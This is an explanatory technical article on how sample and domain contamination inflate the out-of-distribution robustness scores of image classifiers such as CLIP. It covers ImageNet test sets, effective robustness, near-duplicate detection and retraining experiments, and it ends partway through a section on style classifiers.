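# Sample and domain contamination in out-of-distribution robustness benchmarks

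## What out-of-distribution tests measure, and the two kinds of contamination

An image classifier assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "rocking chair". Its developers train it on labelled examples and then measure how often it picks the right category for pictures they held back. When the held-back pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on other kinds of pictures. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test therefore uses pictures that differ systematically from the training data, such as drawings for a classifier trained on photographs. Researchers treat a high score as a sign of robustness, meaning that the classifier should keep working when conditions change.

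That inference holds only if the test pictures are of a kind the model did not see in training. The usual tests date from when most researchers trained on the same curated set of photographs, which nearly guaranteed that this condition was met. Newer models train on hundreds of millions of pictures scraped from the web, including drawings, paintings and sometimes the test pictures themselves. Contamination is the general term for this overlap between training and test data.

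### The ImageNet test sets

The curated set is ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) quotes the instruction to ImageNet's annotators: "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc."

In a shifted test, researchers train a classifier on ImageNet, record its accuracy on ImageNet's own test photographs, and then run it unchanged on a second set of images with the same classes. If the second set covers only some of the classes, they recompute the ordinary accuracy on those classes too. The difference between the two accuracies measures the effect of the shift. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models this way under 213 test conditions. Seven test sets matter most for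 what follows.

| Test set | What changes | How its makers built it |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | The collection process; still photographs | Repeated the collection of ImageNet's own test set, with small differences in the crowdsourcing |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Style: black-and-white sketches | Matched ImageNet's validation set in classes and size |
| ImageNet-R | Style: paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys, tattoos and more | Gathered 30,000 images of 200 classes, mainly from Flickr, and filtered them by hand |
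| ImageNet-A | Difficulty; natural images | Downloaded images of 200 classes and kept those that one particular network got wrong |
| ObjectNet | Background, rotation and viewpoint | Had people photograph real objects in varied scenes; 113 classes overlap with ImageNet |
| DomainNet | Style, in separate parts | Sorted images into real pictures, paintings, clipart, sketches, quick drawings and infographics |
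| ImageNet-C | Image quality | Used software to add noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, or JPEG compression to existing images |

The losses can be large. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, has an error rate of 7.9% on ordinary photographs from the 200 classes in ImageNet-R and 63.9% on the ImageNet-R images. Accuracy also falls by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet-V2, which introduces no deliberate change. A later re-analysis, which Hendrycks and colleagues also cite, corrects for statistical biases in how ImageNet-V2 was assembled and finds a drop of only 3.6 points. ImageNet-A is unusual because its difficulty is relative to the ResNet-50 used to filter its images. Taori and colleagues found that weaker networks score close to chance on it, while for stronger ones each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

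Contamination most affects the test sets that change style. A domain here is a group of images that share a style or recording condition. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) treats ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and most of DomainNet as samples of one "rendition" domain, which covers drawings, paintings, clipart and similar depictions with flat or simplified texture.

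Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, which gives the reason for testing a photograph classifier on sketches. Convolutional networks rely on texture and local detail more than people do. In Wang and colleagues' example, a person can tell a tortoise from a sea turtle by the shape of the shell and feet, but a classifier can do well by recognising water, because people tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea. A sketch removes colour and most texture but keeps the overall shape, so a classifier that has seen only photographs and still recognises sketches is probably using shape. This conclusion is much weaker for a classifier that has also trained on sketches, since it could have learned local cues peculiar to line drawings.

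### Effective robustness

Raw accuracy on a shifted test set is a poor measure of robustness, because models that are more accurate on ordinary photographs tend to be more accurate on other images too. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two tests, compared with five for the first.

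Their remedy is effective robustness, the accuracy a model has on the shifted test beyond what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected at a given ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted it to 78 standard ImageNet models that had no special robustness training. They first converted both accuracies to a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. On that scale the models lie close to a straight line (r² is 1.00 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet).

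As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the baseline models' odds of being right on sketches are always a quarter of their odds on photographs. If a new model gets 80% of photographs right, its odds on photographs are 4 to 1, so the curve gives odds of 1 to 1 on sketches, or 50%. If the model actually gets 62% of sketches right, its effective robustness is 62 − 50 = 12 points. Suppose a second model gets 90% of photographs and 68% of sketches right. Its odds on photographs are 9 to 1, so the curve gives 2.25 to 1 on sketches, or about 69%. Its effective robustness is therefore about −1 point, although it recognises more sketches than the first model.

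A change to a model can raise its effective robustness, ρ, while making it less accurate on both tests, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test from an intervention. They found that robustness to one kind of shift is weak evidence of robustness to another. Across models with some robustness intervention or extra training data, the correlation between effective robustness to software-generated corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was only 0.24. Hendrycks and colleagues were more optimistic about synthetic training images, which cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. But the augmentation methods they tried helped little when the shift was from storefronts in North America to storefronts in France. They concluded that no method they evaluated helped consistently across shifts.

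The baseline β comes from models trained on ImageNet photographs, so ρ partly reflects differences in training data. A classifier trained on sketches can score well above β on ImageNet-Sketch without handling unfamiliar pictures any better. Taori and colleagues found values of ρ as high as 29.1 points on ImageNet-R among models with extra training data, though the gain was uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues had included a model with extra training data in their own comparison, trained on about a billion Instagram images. They did not count its gain as evidence for larger training sets, because Instagram contains renditions and ImageNet excludes them. This is the domain contamination argument, made in a 2020 paper, and it seems to have had little influence on how people read later results.

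### CLIP and LAION

Those results came from CLIP, a model that OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). To train it, OpenAI collected 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet, using 500,000 search queries to cover as many visual concepts as possible. No one labelled the images with classes.

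CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for text. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs. A contrastive loss trains the networks to raise the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between each image and its own text, and to lower it for the roughly one billion mismatched pairings in the batch.

To classify a picture, one writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a goldfish", and computes the vectors for all of these texts and for the picture. The class whose text vector lies closest to the picture's is the prediction. This is zero-shot classification: the model needs no labelled examples from the dataset in question. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, the same as the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's training images as labelled examples.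 (It was not wholly blind to the benchmark. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked performance on full validation sets while developing CLIP.)

On seven natural distribution shifts, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. Radford and colleagues reasoned that a zero-shot model cannot exploit patterns specific to ImageNet because it never trained on that dataset. They added in a footnote that it can still exploit patterns that its training data share with the test data.

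Radford and colleagues also reported a result that is hard to reconcile with a general ability to handle unfamiliar images. CLIP scored 88% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which was worse than a simple statistical model working on raw pixels. They searched the training data and found almost no images resembling MNIST digits. They took this as a sign that CLIP does little to fix brittle generalisation and instead relies on a training set so varied that all test data will be effectively in-distribution, which they called "a naive assumption".

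OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, so most later work on contamination uses a reasonable substitute, LAION-400M, an open set of about 400 million captioned web images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists results for two models of the same design, one trained on OpenAI's data and one on LAION-400M. The model trained on OpenAI's data scores 63.4% on ImageNet, compared with 62.9% for the LAION-400M model. The corresponding scores are 42.3% and 49.4% on ImageNet-Sketch, and 69.2% and 73.5% on ImageNet-R.

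To save computation, researchers often use LAION-200M, which leaves out near-duplicates of other images in the set. This de-duplication does not involve any test set and has little effect on accuracy.

### Tracing CLIP's robustness to its data

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, any of which might have produced its robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) set out to separate five possible causes: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of language in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

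For dataset size, they relied on earlier work by Taori and colleagues, who had trained models on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet and found that accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. Taori and colleagues had also tested a network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection, and it showed no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (ρ was −0.23 points). The subsampling result requires some extrapolation because it covers only sets smaller than ImageNet, and Taori and colleagues noted that size might begin to matter above some threshold.

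To test the role of language, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and natural captions. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images and called the resulting dataset ImageNet-Captions. They then trained one model on the images and captions, using CLIP's method, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both followed roughly the same trend line on the shifted tests, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's already trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness. The comparison is limited because the models were weak. The best caption-trained model scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and at such low accuracy a difference between methods would have been hard to see.

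Another experiment took the opposite approach, keeping CLIP-like data and removing most of the language. Fang and colleagues started with YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images, and a network that had learned from the images alone by matching altered versions of the same picture. They then gave the network class labels for about 11% of the images, assigned only by searching the captions for class names. This model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained with all the captions. The first model's effective robustness was similar to CLIP's and clearly higher than that of models trained on ImageNet.

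The two remaining candidates, prompts and contrastive training, also failed to explain CLIP's robustness. In over a hundred trials with different prompts, any gain in effective robustness was entirely due to lower accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Training on ImageNet with several image-only contrastive methods gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness, and that language helps only indirectly, by making it easy to assemble a varied training set.

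The YFCC experiment makes this conclusion fairly convincing, but "the training distribution" covers two different explanations. A huge variety of photographs may teach a model features that carry over to drawings, or the training set may simply contain many drawings. Fang and colleagues did not separate these possibilities, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out in 2024, and the difference matters a great deal in practice. If photographs alone teach transferable features, there is some reason to expect good performance on a style or condition that the training data lack, but there is much less reason to expect it if CLIP does well on drawings because it trained on them.

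### Sample contamination and domain contamination

Suppose a test item is a sketch of a dog, and the test is meant to measure whether a model can generalize from photographs to sketches.

Sample contamination means that the training data contain copies or near-copies of particular test items. For example, a model tested on a sketch of a dog may have trained on the same sketch, perhaps cropped slightly differently, with a caption that mentions a dog. The model may then get the item right because it memorised the sketch.

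Domain contamination means that the training data contain other items from the test domain, even if they contain no test items. For example, a model tested on a sketch of a dog may never have been trained on that sketch, but it has been trained on other sketches, possibly of dogs or possibly only of other objects. It cannot have memorised the answer, but it has been trained to relate line drawings to words, and the test was supposed to measure whether it could do this without such training.

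Sample contamination can affect a much smaller share of a test set than domain contamination. If 3% of the items in a test set of sketches have copies in the training data, memorising those copies can add at most three percentage points to the overall score, while training on other sketches can raise accuracy across the whole set.

Whether there is domain contamination also depends on what a test is for. ImageNet-V2 consists of photographs, and no one objects to a model having trained on photographs, so the main worry is copies of test images. ImageNet-A has no obvious domain, since its images were chosen because one network misclassified them. For ImageNet-C, domain contamination would mean that the training data include blurred, noisy or foggy pictures. Web data surely include some, since Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr by adding the word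 "blurry" to their searches.

Checks for contamination have mostly looked for copies. Radford and colleagues ran a duplicate detector over 35 evaluation datasets and found little effect on accuracy, but this result only addresses sample contamination. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed every training image that was closer to a test image than anything in ImageNet is, and CLIP kept most of its accuracy after retraining. Even after this removal, the test is easier for CLIP than it was for classifiers trained on ImageNet. ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs but almost no sketches, so a classifier trained on it must generalise from photographs to sketches to recognise a sketch of a dog. CLIP's training set still contains many dogs and many sketches of other things. A high score therefore shows that CLIP can recognise new sketches after training on other sketches, which is an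 easier task and closer to an ordinary held-out test.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) applied an automatic style classifier, set to be strict, to several training sets. It classified at least 7.9% of LAION-200M (about 16 million images) as renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. After images close to the test sets were removed from LAION-200M, its share of renditions was still at least 6.4%. When they trained CLIP on photographs alone, it lost more than half of its accuracy on most rendition tests.

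The 2023 paper did not claim to measure true OOD performance, and it left open whether CLIP can combine sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognise a sketch of a dog. It also expressed doubt that anyone could define the domain well enough to remove it. A rule that excludes all sketches would still need to specify whether tattoos and small drawings on objects in otherwise ordinary photographs count as sketches.

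## Finding and removing near-copies of test images

Researchers can estimate how much copied images raise a test score in two ways. They can delete the copied items from the test set and recompute the accuracy, which takes little compute because the model does not change. They can also delete the matching images from the training data and train a new model, which takes far more compute but keeps the test fixed and shows what the deleted images contributed. For CLIP, both approaches suggest that exact and near-exact copies have little effect on the score. The main retraining experiment also removed many images that were only similar to test images, and those had a larger effect.

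### Deleting copied items from the test set

Radford and colleagues considered removing duplicates before they trained CLIP, but chose to measure the overlap after training instead. Removing duplicates first would have required knowing every test set in advance, and adding a test set later would have meant either an expensive retraining or a score inflated by an unknown amount.

For each of 35 evaluation datasets, they ran a duplicate detector that finds the training images most similar to each test image. They inspected the matches by eye and chose a similarity threshold for that dataset, aiming for very few false matches while catching as many real ones as possible. The threshold divides the full test set, All, into Overlap (images with a match above the threshold) and Clean (the rest). Their estimate of the inflation is

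inflation = acc(All) − acc(Clean)

Since acc(All) is a weighted average of acc(Overlap) and acc(Clean), the difference acc(All) − acc(Clean) equals p × [acc(Overlap) − acc(Clean)], where p is the share of test images in Overlap. Copies can therefore raise a score substantially only if they are common and the model does much better on them than on other images.

The median overlap across datasets was 2.2% and the mean was 3.2%. Nine datasets had no detected overlap, including ObjectNet, whose images are newer than CLIP's training set. The estimated inflation exceeded 0.1 points on only seven datasets, and it was statistically significant on only two of those after a correction for testing many datasets. The largest estimate was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs in which 12.1% of the images had copies in the training set. By the formula above, CLIP was about five points more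 accurate on the copied images than on the others.

Country211, which tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken, had the most overlap (21.5%), because its images came from a Flickr collection that also supplied some of CLIP's training data. Yet the copies raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Radford and colleagues found that many of the copied images had captions that did not mention the location. A copied image probably helps much more when its caption states the answer.

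Radford and colleagues named two weaknesses in this analysis. They could not check how many copies the detector had missed among 400 million images, and the Overlap and Clean images might differ in difficulty. On Kinetics-700, a video dataset, many of the "overlaps" were black frames between scenes, which made accuracy on Overlap appear 20% lower. On CIFAR-100, whose images have very low resolution, many matches were different small birds or planes. Such differences could hide a benefit from memorised images.

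The second weakness is the main objection in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, a pilot study by Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), a different group from the makers of ImageNet-Sketch. They called CLIP's overlap analysis "not rigorous" because it assumes that overlapping images have the same distribution as the rest of the test set. They used one of CLIP's image networks to find and delete test images that resemble pictures in YFCC100M, a large Flickr collection. CLIP's accuracy then fell on ImageNet-V2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet, a synthetic test set that changes the texture of ImageNet photographs. They took this as a sign that data overlap explains part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts.

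The objection is fair, but it also applies to Wang and colleagues' own check. They too compared accuracy before and after deleting test items, so the ImageNet-V2 photographs they deleted may simply have been easier than average. YFCC100M is also an imperfect substitute for CLIP's training data, which included only a filtered subset of it, so CLIP may never have trained on some of the supposed copies. They describe the check as an initial attempt, and it adds little to what Radford and colleagues had found.

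### Nearest-neighbour similarity

Changing the training data avoids this problem, because every model is then tested on the same images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this in their 2023 paper on CLIP's train-test similarity, published at ICLR in 2024. They first needed a measure of how similar two images are.

They ran all the training and test images through the image network of a CLIP model (ViT-B/16+) and compared the resulting vectors, called embeddings, by cosine similarity. For two images with embeddings a and b, this is

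s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Identical images have a similarity of 1. Mayilvahanan and colleagues chose CLIP embeddings because earlier work had found that they reflect both the subject and the style of an image and agree well with human judgements of similarity.

For a test image t and a training set D, the nearest-neighbour similarity is the similarity between t and the closest image in D:

s_test(t, D) = max over x in D of s(t, x)

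Each training image x likewise has a nearest-neighbour similarity to a test set T:

s_train(x, T) = max over t in T of s(t, x)

Mayilvahanan and colleagues first used these quantities to count near-duplicates. They treated a test image as having a near-duplicate if some training image lay within 0.05 of it in the embedding space, a threshold that allows for small shifts and crops. They also counted how many test images have a closer neighbour in LAION-400M than in ImageNet's training set.

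| Test set | Near-duplicate in ImageNet | Near-duplicate in LAION-400M | Closer to LAION-400M than to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 1,336 of 50,000 (2.67%) | 70 (0.14%) | 16.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 18 of 50,889 (0.04%) | 1,553 (3.1%) | 97.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 104 of 30,000 (0.3%) | 297 (1.0%) | 87.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 10 of 7,500 (0.1%) | 5 (0.1%) | 47.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10 of 10,000 (0.1%) | 24 (0.2%) | 39.0% |
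| ObjectNet | 0 of 18,574 | 0 | 63.2% |

Copies of test sketches are far more common in LAION-400M than in ImageNet, but only about one sketch in 33 has a copy there. Many more sketches have a neighbour in LAION-400M that is closer than any image in ImageNet but is not a copy. The first row shows that ImageNet's training set also contains near-duplicates of 2.67% of its own validation images, which may slightly inflate the ordinary accuracy of the baseline models. That would make their sketch accuracy look a little low for their ordinary accuracy, and CLIP's effective robustness look a little high.

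Nearest-neighbour similarity also predicts which test images CLIP classifies correctly. Accuracy is 35% for sketches whose nearest neighbour has a similarity of 0.38, and rises to as much as 69% for sketches with a similarity close to 1, which are effectively in the training set. The trend appears in the other ImageNet test sets too.

This correlation does not show that the neighbours cause the higher accuracy, because a clear, typical drawing of a common animal will tend to have many similar images on the web and also be easier to recognise. CLIP gets nearly a third of the duplicated sketches wrong, so training on a picture does not guarantee that the model will recognise it. CLIP recognises 69% of the 3.1% of sketches with near-duplicates and 49.4% of all sketches, so it must recognise about 48.8% of the others. Deleting the duplicated sketches from the test would lower the score by about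 0.6 points.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP's accuracy depends on training images that are similar to the test set. They removed 50, 100 or 150 million images from LAION-200M and retrained CLIP each time. Accuracy fell much faster when they removed the most similar images first than when they removed images at random. Removing the least similar images first did little harm to accuracy until only 100 million images were left.

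One alternative explanation is that the images closest to the test set are also the best training images in general, for example because they are clearer. The researchers tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN), which look nothing like the ImageNet test sets. In several cases, removing the images closest to an ImageNet test set improved accuracy on the digits, so these images are specifically useful for ImageNet-like tests.

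The experiment also shows how much test scores depend on which data a developer keeps. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on the 100 million images in LAION-200M closest to any of six test sets. It averaged 50.7% on those tests, the same as when trained on all of LAION-200M. When trained on 100 million images that a de-duplication method had selected without reference to the tests, it averaged 43.7%. They present their selection method as a research tool and do not recommend it for ordinary use. A developer who filtered web data this way would get better benchmark scores, but not necessarily a model that is better for any other purpose.

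### Similarity-gap pruning

Removing 50 million or more images takes out too many to isolate the effect of the closest ones. The central experiment aims to make LAION no closer to any test image than ImageNet is. It uses ImageNet as the reference because the shifted tests are out-of-distribution relative to ImageNet.

For this purpose Mayilvahanan and colleagues define the similarity gap of a training set D as the set of nearest-neighbour similarities for all test images in T:

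S(D, T) = { s_test(t, D) : t in T }

Despite its name, the similarity gap is a list of similarities, one per test image, and not a single difference. Each similarity in ImageNet's list serves as the cut-off for one test image. If L is the large training set, the pruned set is

L_pruned = { x in L : s(t, x) ≤ s_test(t, ImageNet) for every t in T }

In words, a training image stays only if it is no closer to any test image than the closest ImageNet image is.

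Suppose a test sketch of a goldfish has a similarity of 0.55 to its nearest ImageNet image, a photograph (all numbers here are invented). LAION contains a cropped copy of the sketch (0.97), another goldfish sketch (0.80), a carp sketch (0.62) and a rocking chair sketch (0.40). The rule removes the first three. It keeps the rocking chair sketch unless it is too close to another test image, such as a test sketch of a rocking chair.

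The rule also removes many images that are not copies. ImageNet contains few drawings, so the cut-offs for test sketches are low, and many LAION drawings of similar things exceed them. For ImageNet-Sketch, the rule removed 8.3 million images, or about 164 per test sketch.

The definition holds exactly only if the large set contains the small one, since otherwise the pruned set could end up further from some test images than ImageNet is. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore added ImageNet's training images to LAION-200M, with captions of the form "a photo of a {object class}". They pruned the combined set once for each of six test sets and once for all six together, then trained a CLIP model (ViT-B/32) from scratch on each pruned set. Each training run took several days on eight A100 processors.

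| Test set used for pruning | Images removed | Accuracy on that test set before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 377,340 | 68.66% | 68.62% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.21% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.90% | 69.48% |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 23.33% | 22.99% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 274,325 | 59.70% | 59.84% |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 43.99% | 43.73% |

Accuracy fell by 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.4 points on ImageNet-R, and barely changed on the other four test sets. The drop on sketches is too large to be random variation between training runs, since pruning for the four test sets of natural images changed accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by at most 0.7 points. Pruning for all six test sets removed 12.4 million images and gave similar accuracy, 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 67.9% on ImageNet-R. When the researchers repeated the experiment without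 adding ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 48.6% to 43.2%.

After pruning for ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP is still far better on sketches than an ImageNet-trained model with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs would be. It classifies 68.3% of ordinary validation photographs correctly. At that level, the trend line for ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% accuracy on sketches, but CLIP scores 44.8%. Pruning lowers its effective robustness on sketches from about 36 points to 31, so the removed images account for roughly 15% of the original figure. A direct comparison also shows CLIP's advantage, since an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 listed by Mayilvahanan and colleagues is more accurate on ordinary photographs (77.2%) but recognises only 27.6% of sketches.

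### How much of the loss comes from copies

The 5.4-point drop is about nine times the rough estimate of 0.6 points for near-duplicates. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one comes from deleting test items and the other from retraining. Still, most of the drop probably comes from losing drawings that resembled test sketches but were not copies.

The results for ImageNet-R support this reading. The model trained without the images closest to ImageNet-Sketch scored 69.35% on ImageNet-R, slightly below the 69.48% of the model trained without the images closest to ImageNet-R. If memorised test items were the main cause, pruning for ImageNet-R should have lowered the ImageNet-R score much more than pruning for ImageNet-Sketch did. Mayilvahanan and colleagues attribute the effect to the two test sets' overlap in style. Similarity-gap pruning therefore removes sample contamination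 along with a small part of the domain contamination, and the domain part seems to matter more.

### What the experiment left open

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high train-test similarity is a factor in CLIP's performance, but not the most important one, and cannot explain it alone. Their data support this well. The evidence is much weaker for their claim that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its training data to learn features that generalise better, because the experiment did not vary diversity while holding everything else fixed. They left that for future work.

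Pruning equalises only the closest neighbour of each test image, so the datasets can still differ in how many other training images lie just beyond the cut-off. After pruning for ImageNet-Sketch, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found 8.9 million images within about 10% of the cut-off in LAION-200M, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. They expect these images to strongly influence CLIP's performance. The pruned set still contains many renditions, so many of these images may be drawings, and the experiment does not measure true out-of-distribution performance.

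Because ImageNet is the reference, a test image with a copy in ImageNet gets a cut-off close to 1, and the rule removes almost nothing for that image. In the ImageNet validation set, 1,336 images have near-duplicates in ImageNet, and these near-duplicates all stayed in the training data. The unchanged score of 68.6% shows that LAION adds no advantage beyond ImageNet's own, but memorised validation images may still contribute to that score.

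The retraining results also cover only one CLIP architecture and one family of classification tests. The researchers considered datasets of wildlife-camera and satellite images but rejected them because CLIP, without extra training, recognised only 7.5% of the wildlife-camera images and 13.0% of the satellite images. They computed similarities to LAION-400M images for photographs of celebrities with glasses or hats, and for birds against land or water backgrounds. CLIP was again more accurate on images with closer neighbours in LAION-400M, but the researchers did not retrain it for these tests, so this is only a correlation.

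### Overlap checks in current practice

Few developers retrain a large model to measure overlap, and most recent checks only search for copies. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 17.3 million training images for models that answer questions about pictures, is a partial exception because its developers also retrained a small model. They compared its images with those of 66 public benchmarks using a copy-detection network, which is trained to recognise the same image after edits such as cropping. They flagged any training image with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to a benchmark image. They did the same for three older collections, then retrained a model with 460 million parameters on each collection without its flagged images and measured the change in the average score on 11 benchmarks.

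| Training collection | Images | Share flagged | Flagged images (calculated) | Drop after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 1.02% | 176,000 | 1.6 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 2.15% | 54,000 | 2.7 points |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 2.29% | 124,000 | 3.7 points |
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 3.05% | 61,000 | 2.8 points |

Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that contamination does not explain FineVision's advantage over the older collections, and the drops support that, since the older collections lost more. The contamination rates are harder to interpret. They are shares of the training images, whereas Radford and colleagues reported shares of the test images. FineVision has the lowest rate but, because it is much larger, the most flagged images. The size of the drop does not closely follow either the rate or the number of flagged images. The share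 of each benchmark's images that have a copy in the training data would be more useful.

The drops of 1.6 to 3.7 points are also larger than any that Radford and colleagues found, but the settings differ. For example, CLIP's training data pair a copied image with whatever caption its web page had, whereas FineVision pairs images with questions and answers, which may be much closer to the benchmark's questions. The drops may not come from removing copies alone. FineVision includes data from ChartQA and DocVQA, two collections of questions about charts and documents that are also among the 11 benchmarks. Wiedmann and colleagues show that the 0.95 threshold wrongly flags some charts that share a template with a test chart but contain different numbers. Removing these charts reduces domain contamination, because the model gets less practice on that kind of chart. To separate this effect from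 that of removing copies, one would need to remove equally many unflagged images of the same kinds and retrain.

Wiedmann and colleagues left the flagged images in FineVision when they released it, because a flag does not prove contamination. They also published their detection code and the benchmark embeddings, so users can filter the collection before training on it.

*Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) illustrates the easier approach of cleaning the test set. The researchers searched three public training sets for copies of 25,417 evaluation images, using a different copy-detection network with a threshold of 0.604169. They looked through the 1,195 candidate pairs and confirmed only 15 overlapping evaluation images, or 0.06%. Deleting those images changed the average retrieval score of each of three models by at most 0.02 points.

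### What an embedding threshold misses

The thresholds of 0.95 and 0.604169 are not comparable because each network represents images differently. The same pair of images can score 0.9 in one network and 0.6 in another. A contamination rate therefore means little without the name of the network, the threshold and the number of flagged pairs that were real copies. In the 2026 check, counting the flagged pairs without inspecting them would have greatly overstated the overlap.

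A single threshold also works better for some kinds of images than others. Wiedmann and colleagues chose 0.95 after inspecting examples by hand. This threshold caught photographs with mild crops or changes in brightness but missed matching hand drawings that scored just below it. It also flagged the templated charts, which scored just above it, and lowering it to catch the drawings would flag even more charts. ImageNet-Sketch and much of ImageNet-R consist of drawings, so a threshold tuned on photographs may understate contamination in these robustness tests. Setting a separate threshold for each test set, as Radford and colleagues did, reduces the problem but requires more inspection by hand.

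Inspecting flagged pairs reveals false matches but not copies that the detector missed. Radford and colleagues' detector was almost perfect on the artificial task they trained it on, but they could not verify that this held for 400 million web images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues likewise could not guarantee that they had removed every highly similar image. Their similarity scores correlated with those from a larger CLIP model at between 0.80 (ObjectNet) and 0.93 (ImageNet validation and ImageNet-V2). This suggests that the choice of CLIP model matters little, but both models may overlook the same resemblances because they learned from captioned web images in the same way. Comparing the scores with those from a copy-detection network would be a stronger test.

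Comparing image embeddings also leaves out the captions. The Country211 result suggests that a copy with an uninformative caption has little effect, while one whose caption names the right class could teach the model the answer directly. An overlap rate counts both equally, so a more careful check would also record whether the caption contains the answer.

Even a perfect copy detector would address only sample contamination. To measure the effect of domain contamination, researchers have to remove all images in the test set's style from the training data, including drawings that don't closely resemble any test image.

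## Retraining a model without the test domain

Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted LAION-200M by style, trained CLIP from scratch on photographs alone, and compared it with a CLIP model trained on the same number of unsorted images. Their 2024 paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025.

A year earlier, the same group had doubted that anyone could define a domain such as "sketches" well enough to remove it from a web dataset. In the 2024 experiment, they kept only images that were almost certainly photographs and discarded everything doubtful, so they didn't need to find every rendition. This is wasteful, but LAION-200M is so large that 57 million photographs remained after they discarded more than two-thirds of it.

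### Sorting images by texture

Images are labelled by texture. An image is natural if it preserves fine-grained texture, as photographs and high-quality computer renders do. It is a rendition if its textures are flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. A third label, ambiguous, covers images with elements of both or neither, and images that are mainly text.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues wrote a handbook for labelling difficult images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. A photograph with a watermark is natural, and so is a real object with a common logo. A stylised object on a plain wall or a bedsheet is a rendition. A tattoo is ambiguous if the hand or back it is on is clearly visible, and so is a sculpture surrounded by real objects. The handbook counts a blurry or grainy image as natural if its texture survives, as a rendition if it has lost significant texture, and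 as ambiguous if little texture remains. The last two descriptions overlap, so two careful people could label the same image differently.

One annotator labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M by correcting labels proposed by a rough classifier, at 750 to 1,000 images an hour, and then went over the labels again. The researchers also labelled 1,000 images from each of 12 ImageNet and DomainNet test sets. As a check, two more people relabelled 3,000 of the LAION images, and the majority vote agreed with the original label for 93% of them. That figure is probably a little high, because the original label seems to have been one of the three votes and all the annotators were among the paper's authors.

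### Two classifiers and a strict threshold

200 million images are too many to label by hand, so the researchers trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled LAION images. They kept 3,000 for validation (choosing between classifiers and setting their thresholds) and 3,000 for a final test.

Precision and recall measure how well such a classifier finds one class, for example natural images:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

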